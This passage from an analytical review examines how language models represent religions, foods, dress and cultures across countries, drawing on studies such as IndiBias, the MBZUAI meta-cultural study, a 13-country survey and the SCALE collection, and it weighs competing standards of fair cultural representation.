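According to the abstract, models fail to represent the religious views of minorities in particular. The reported survey results do not show this, because they compare each model with a whole country rather than with a minority such as Indian Muslims. The evidence on minorities comes from IndiBias, a separate stereotype test in which GPT-4o-mini chose the more plausible of two scenarios about Indian religious groups. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, originally designed for ranking chess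 players, and subtracted each group's rating for positive scenarios from its rating for negative ones.

| Group | Negative minus positive rating |
|---|---|
| Shia Muslims | +28.9 |
| Sunni Muslims | +23.3 |
| Jains | +16.8 |
| Parsis | +16.5 |
| Buddhists | +4.3 |
| Christians | −5.0 |
| Sikhs | −9.3 |
| Sufis | −10.1 |
| Hindus | −13.0 |

Hindus, the majority, had the most favourable result, while Shia and Sunni Muslims had the least favourable. The results do not divide neatly into majority and minority, since Sikhs, Christians and Sufis are minorities too. The differences are also modest. In chess, a 29-point rating lead gives a player about a 54% chance of beating the opponent. A test of which scenario seems plausible measures what a model associates with Jains, not whether it can describe what Jains believe.

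### Food, drink and dress

None of these experiments tests whether a model can describe what members of a religion eat, drink and wear. Seth and colleagues used food and dress only as clues to a story's religion. AllFaith scores a wrong statement about prayer the same as a right one, and the conversion test scores only encouragement. Other projects did collect statements on such subjects, but nobody rated GPT-3's sentences about religions, and GPT-3.5's catalogue has few entries for any religion.

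The closest evidence comes from tests of Islamic law, which includes rules on food, drink and clothing. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested models on the rulings of the four major Sunni schools, which sometimes disagree. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but every model did worse in Arabic than in English. *JaleesBench* cites a broader test covering seven schools, on which the best model got 68% right and had a hallucination rate of 21%. These tests cover only the rules, so a model that does well on them may still be wrong about what people do, such as how many Muslims in Turkey drink wine although Islamic law forbids it.

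A direct test could follow the design of the GPT-3 experiment, but with members of each religion rating the sentences about their own religion. The raters would have to come from several countries, because a Muslim woman in Senegal and one in Indonesia may dress quite differently. A sentence about "Muslim clothing" therefore has the same problem as one about "Indian food".

### Traditions missing from the tests

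Research on religion in language models is scarce. Carty, Fulda and Reade (2026), in *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied*, reviewed over 12,000 papers on bias in these models and found that religion received much less attention than other subjects. The existing research covers few traditions. Israelsen and colleagues included no tribal or folk religions and recommend studying them next. They also left out Orthodox Christianity, Jainism, Taoism and Shinto. Seth and colleagues grouped tribal religions, Christianity, Sikhism, Buddhism and Jainism as "other" because the stories mentioned them so rarely. Slides on the AllFaith research from the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) call for a broader coalition of traditions to improve both coverage and legitimacy.

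Indigenous religions are especially hard to include. Many have no single sacred text or central authority, so a researcher cannot easily list correct answers. *Modeling the Sacred* (2024) reports estimates of several thousand religions worldwide, a disputed number, and warns that many will disappear along with their followers' languages.

The available text may also describe these religions from an outsider's perspective, or not cover them at all. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2024) found that at least 12 of the papers it reviewed used religious texts as data, mainly the Bible and Jehovah's Witnesses publications. A model trained on such texts could learn to write in Twi or Ewe from material that covers the Gospels far more than the libations some speakers of those languages pour for their ancestors.

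## What fair treatment of cultures would require

A researcher who says that a model mentions Japan too often, or Indonesia too seldom, is assuming how often it should mention each country. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), a paper on the mix of people in AI-generated pictures, notes that fairness can mean equal outcomes, equal opportunity or other principles that sometimes conflict. It asks developers to state their target openly. The same advice applies to descriptions of food, dress and festivals.

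### Four standards

One could hold a model to at least four standards: describing all cultures with equal accuracy, describing them with equal specificity, treating no culture as the default, and giving each attention in proportion to its population or need.

Equal accuracy requires statements about every group to be true equally often. Readers usually can't spot mistakes about a country they have never visited. If a model is right about Germany 95% of the time and about Bolivia 70% of the time, readers will trust both descriptions equally, and Bolivians will have to deal with the misunderstandings. But a model can meet this standard by making only generic statements.

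Equal specificity requires descriptions of every group to contain a similar share of statements that distinguish that group from others. If a model's answers name 40 Italian dishes but describe Chadian food only as meat and vegetables, they imply that Chad has no distinctive cuisine. They also give a Chadian pupil no useful details for an essay about home.

The no-default standard forbids treating one way of life as the unstated norm. *Computational Orientalism* (2026), which sets out a scoring scheme for text about the Middle East, allows the use of a Western framework but counts it as a fault to present that framework as simply analysis rather than one intellectual tradition among many. By the same reasoning, a model may describe a white wedding dress, as long as it doesn't call that dress normal and every other one "traditional". A default also makes extra work for people outside it, who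 have to name their country in every question.

Proportional attention matters when a model can choose which places to mention. The argument for making attention proportional to population is that every person counts equally. Qadri and colleagues showed that a model's travel advice can be far from proportional. They collected 280 answers to prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" No answer named a city in western, eastern or central Africa, while 49% named one in southern Europe. London was the only northern European city named. Attention could instead be based on need. Guidebooks already describe France at length, so a model may do more good by describing places that few other sources cover.

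### Velland and Kessia

An invented example shows how these standards conflict. A publisher wants a model to write 120 sentences for a school website about two countries, Velland, which has 110 million people, and Kessia, which has 10 million. The model has learned hundreds of reliable, specific facts about Velland but only 20 about Kessia. Once it has used those 20, any other specific sentence it writes about Kessia is a guess that is right half the time. It can also write generic sentences, which are always right.

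| Approach | Sentences, Velland / Kessia | True, Velland / Kessia | Specific, Velland / Kessia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid errors | 60 / 60 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 33% |
| Be equally specific | 60 / 60 | 100% / 67% | 100% / 100% |
| Follow population | 110 / 10 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Dividing space by population leaves Kessia with two sentences each on food, drinks, clothing, rituals and traditions, and omits half of the model's reliable information about the country, even though this division looks best in the table. It also makes Velland the default, because a pupil who reads a random sentence will read about Velland 11 times out of 12. Equal space avoids this but gives each Kessian 11 times as much attention as each Vellander. A publisher guided by need might give Kessia the most space, since pupils can read about Velland elsewhere.

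Some of these conflicts come from missing information. With 40 more reliable facts about Kessia, the model could write 60 true and specific sentences about each country. But more facts would not settle whether Kessia should get 10 sentences or 60, because that depends on whether we owe equal treatment to people or to cultures.

The choice of target can change a measured bias as much as a change of model would. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests such as "a CEO in the United States", which leave the person's background to the model. They compared the mix of people in the outputs with targets derived from geography, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), and the models scored 0.51 to 0.61. They then compared the same outputs with targets that gave every category an equal share, and the scores for individual comparisons changed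 by 0.28 to 0.36 on average.

### Distinctive or typical

Describing every culture with equal specificity raises a further problem, because it favors whatever sets a group apart. The case for favoring such details is strong, since a description of Chad that would fit any country implies that there is nothing to know about Chad. Generic descriptions harm small groups most, because the safest statement about a country usually describes its majority.

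The most distinctive customs often belong to special occasions, as the two lists about Chinese clothing showed, so a model rewarded only for distinctiveness would learn to write about China as a place of ceremonies. *Computational Orientalism* treats enchantment with the East and contempt for it as versions of the same fault, since both place the East beyond ordinary understanding. It also looks for text that describes Eastern cultures as still modernizing and Western ones as already modern.

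MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues use the sociologist John Urry's term "tourist gaze" to argue that models already emphasize what visitors find striking and miss what matters to residents. Their data give this claim limited support, because residents who were asked what was most important in their culture named many of the same things as tourists. One French answer was the baguette, the beret and snails. Buildings and other physical spaces made up 45% of everything residents mentioned, perhaps because they were first asked about "cultural artifacts".

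The close match between the three models' errors is also weaker evidence of exoticism than it seems. The team counted each of 11 facets at most once per answer, so a long answer that touches on all 11 gives each facet a share of 9%, which is 36 points too low for buildings. If all three models write long, wide-ranging answers, their errors will match almost perfectly whether or not any of them favours the exotic. The paper describes the models' output as balanced and encyclopedic, which is closer to the opposite of a tourist's view. The sombreros and pyramids that models add when rewriting image prompts are better evidence of exoticism.

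One way to include distinctive facts about a country without making it seem exotic is to state how common a practice is. "Many Chinese brides wear red for part of the wedding, and many also wear a white dress" is more accurate than "Chinese brides wear red", and just as informative. The qualification has to be informative, though. "Some people in India eat meat" is certain to be true but tells the reader little. A survey figure or the word "most" would be more useful. Survey figures exist for vegetarianism but not for most customs.

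Another is to name the region or group, as in the earlier example of jallikattu in Tamil Nadu. This requires more detailed knowledge, and a model without it may just replace a national stereotype with a regional one.

A description can also include modern life that the country shares with others. A sentence saying that most people in China usually wear the same sorts of clothes as people elsewhere is barely distinctive, but it stops sentences about wedding clothes and opera costumes from misleading readers. Tests that average the distinctiveness of each sentence would penalise a description for including it. Judging the whole description by what a reader would wrongly conclude from it would avoid this penalty.

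### How much difference there is to report

Equal specificity also assumes that there is something specific to report, which is more true of some areas of culture than others. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a study of eight models, nine areas of culture and 170 countries, tried to measure this. The university MBZUAI describes the study in *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026).

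The researchers asked a model the same question about every country, recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer, and mapped how similar those probabilities were between countries. They summarised each map with two numbers. Effective rank is roughly the number of distinct patterns, so on the usual definition a map with five equal blocks, each made up of identical countries, would score 5. The spectral gap ratio is high when countries resemble each other and low when they differ. The table gives the researchers' example of each combination, with a last column on what it would mean for a fair description.

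| Example | Distinct patterns | Agreement across countries | What a description could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Few | High | Almost nothing distinctive |
| Currency | Many | Low | A separate fact for each country |
| Food | Many | High | Shared staples, then local dishes |
| Religion | Few | Low, with countries in separate blocks | Practices shared within a block, then local variations |

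It makes more sense to compare countries within one facet of culture, such as religion, than to expect every facet to be equally distinctive. A model that had to be equally specific about everything would invent differences in how countries number their houses, and would describe a fast that Muslims keep in many countries as distinctively Moroccan. A description can also include the neighbours that share a custom, so that biryani is presented as a dish of both India and Pakistan, not as one country's dish that the other borrowed.

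All eight models treated food like currency, as if each country's cuisine were unrelated to any other's. The researchers think the models have learned national dishes as separate, stereotyped labels. They may be right, but the human evidence MBZUAI reports does not clearly support this. Eighty people, five from each of 16 world regions, ranked the nine areas by how much they expected answers to vary. They expected answers about convenience foods to vary relatively little, but they too placed national dishes near currency. The ranking also can't show whether people think neighbouring countries form clusters.

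The method may hide similarities between dishes. If it counts "plov" and "pilaf" as separate answers, two countries that cook rice in much the same way will look as different as two countries that use different currencies.

*CultureScore* (2026), which presents a test for video generators, compared written profiles of ten countries on greetings, etiquette, family, religion and important dates. Religion varied most, with an average similarity of 0.445 and a range from 0.255 to 0.651. Two countries could be similar on one subject and far apart on another, so a single measure of how "different" a country is would be misleading. However, the profiles all came from one website, and the similarity scores partly reflect vocabulary, so two passages about prayer can look unrelated because they name different gods.

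### How much variety to want

Whether a model should give everyone the same answer depends on the request. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts tasks by their aim. For factual questions, differences between answers are usually errors, while in creative work they are welcome. When the aim is fair representation, answers that are too similar leave some people out. When the aim is safety, answers should be consistent.

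On this account, a model should give the same answer every time someone asks when Ramadan begins, but it should vary its stories when people ask for one about a Moroccan family. A thousand stories about the same fasting family would be a stereotype even if each were accurate.

A single request can have several aims. Someone who asks what Ethiopians eat wants facts, but more than one answer is true. Dhingra warns that training for factual consistency can suppress cultural variation, though the framework only identifies such conflicts and does not resolve them. Veselovsky and colleagues found a related trade-off between how well a model's answers fit a local culture and how varied they are. A developer who makes stories about Japan more Japanese may therefore make them more alike.

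A system can sometimes ask the user instead of choosing between a default culture and suggestions from all over the world. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) argues that researchers should test whether a system recognises that practices vary, as well as how many facts it gets right. A system that recognises this could ask which country a user means before suggesting a breakfast.

The MBZUAI study tested this idea in 1,200 conversations about recipes, in which GPT-4o played users modelled on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. The Llama models, whose rankings of variation had closely matched people's, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. But seven of the volunteers, after reading a sample of the conversations, found the recipes repetitive, shallow and often clichéd. Asking good questions helps only if the model also knows enough to use the answers.

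### Who should decide

An obvious way to choose among standards is to ask the people described. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,629 adults in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. The countries were India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates in Asia; France, Germany and Italy in Europe; the United States, Mexico and Brazil in the Americas; and Nigeria and Cameroon in Africa.

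Respondents chose the three social identities, out of 19, that they considered most important when thinking about culture. The most common choices were religion or tradition (48%), family (39%), nationality (36%) and ethnicity or tribe (34%). Religion or tradition ranged from 32% in Italy and South Korea to 71% in Cameroon. Education came first in Italy (60%), and the area where people live came first in Japan (53%). The researchers conclude that developers should look beyond geography when they study culture.

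In the survey, the share of people who said some part of their culture should never appear in generative AI ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon. Examples included prayers, ancestral libations, sacred texts and historical traumas such as slavery. The paper calls this a "significant global consensus", but there was no majority for it in any country, and more people said yes than no only in Cameroon, Italy, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Respondents also considered inaccurate results more harmful than no result, which is a reason for a model to state that it lacks information about a country like Kessia instead of guessing. The team asked what AI should do when it is unsure how to depict a culture, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

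The sample has gaps. Only 56 people took part in Cameroon. The paper describes the sample as nationally representative, but its table shows that every Nigerian respondent was under 35 and more than half of the Americans were under 25. The survey was online, and people in India and Nigeria could answer only in English.

The researchers say they weighted the survey's combined results by each country's population, but the 48% figure for religion or tradition matches the unweighted count of 2,729 people. Weighting by population would raise the figure to about 54%, and India would account for nearly half of the result.

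The priorities people report also depend on how they are asked. Religion or tradition came first when respondents chose from a list, but religious rituals made up only 3% of what people in nine of the countries mentioned in their own words. Some of this contrast comes from labelling. For example, one Indian respondent named two Hindu holy sites, and the software classified them as architecture.

Van Liemt and colleagues recommend that AI systems leave out the most sacred material and depict other religious subjects only when they can do so accurately. They suggest that members of each community, such as religious scholars in the Emirates, help set the rules and check the results. This would give people more control over how others see them. But a scholar may describe what believers ought to do rather than what they do, and may not speak for dissenters or minorities. If a model refused to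 discuss prayer because a third of Nigerians object to something similar, it would also leave out what many Nigerians consider central. Explaining a prayer may offend far fewer people than inventing a picture of one, so the rules should treat the two separately.

Different people should judge different qualities of a statement about a group. Members of the group are best placed to say whether it is true or insulting, but they may be poor judges of whether it describes something distinctive about them, because that requires knowing how other people live.

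*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) proposes judging models by whether they help or hinder what the philosopher Nancy Fraser calls "parity of participation", meaning that everyone can take part in social life as an equal. The paper argues that this question is deeper than accuracy. This standard helps rank faults. A wrong ingredient in a description of a noodle soup hardly affects anyone's standing, but thousands of stories that portray one religion's followers as uneducated might. A model's effect on participation is much harder to measure than its accuracy, because raters who judge its sentences can't observe how they later affect people's standing.

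### A collection to fill the gaps

Meeting any of these standards takes more information about neglected cultures. Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, built a collection called SCALE to help supply it. SCALE lists named things, such as lavash for food in Armenia, from 29 countries in 20 languages. The team gathered them in three ways:

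- A program collected dishes, garments, festivals, landmarks, historical events, athletes and sports teams from Wikidata.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro listed items that were not already in the collection, up to 300 for each country and topic. The team ranked these by how often they appear in web searches, and three local people checked the least popular 30%.
- People in nine of the countries contributed dishes, clothing and festivals, which added about 200 new items per topic.

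An item passed the check if at least one of the three local checkers approved it. This protects regional customs but lets in mistakes. Suppose 30% of a country's people know a regional dish. The dish has a 66% chance of passing, compared with 22% if two approvals were required. But if each checker has a 10% chance of approving an invented dish, that dish passes 27% of the time, compared with 3% under the stricter rule.

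SCALE still has large gaps. Pakistan and Bangladesh, with over 400 million people between them, are not among its 29 countries. SCALE assigns each country only one main language, such as Hindi for India and English for Nigeria. Nobody checked the more popular 70% of Gemini's items. Landmarks and historical events make up about 90% of the collection, while food and clothing are scarce. The entries don't record how common an item is or who uses it, so a model could learn the name of a garment from SCALE without learning that people wear it only at weddings.

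The team used SCALE to see which countries Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mention when a prompt names none, as in "My friend is a chef, what dishes can I recommend to them?" The table shows the average percentage of answers that included something from each country, for all seven topics and for food, festivals and clothing alone.

| Country | Gemini, all topics | Gemini, food, festivals and clothing | GPT-4o, all topics | GPT-4o, food, festivals and clothing |
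|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63 | 44 | 53 | 57 |
| China | 34 | 41 | 42 | 57 |
| India | 33 | 39 | 39 | 53 |
| Japan | 15 | 20 | 22 | 36 |
| Indonesia | 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Nigeria | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The United States appears most often by a wide margin across all topics combined, but much of that lead comes from sport, landmarks and history, and it nearly vanishes for food, festivals and clothing. Even on those three topics, the counts are far from proportional to population. If they were proportional, China and India would each appear about four times as often as the United States, and Indonesia about four fifths as often. Each topic had only five prompts, and one of the clothing prompts asked about the 1920s.

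The percentages also depend on what SCALE contains, since an answer counts only if it includes a listed item. For example, an answer that names only a Moroccan dish missing from the list does not count. Gaps in the collection can therefore look like gaps in the model, especially for the 20 countries where the team did not ask local people to contribute.
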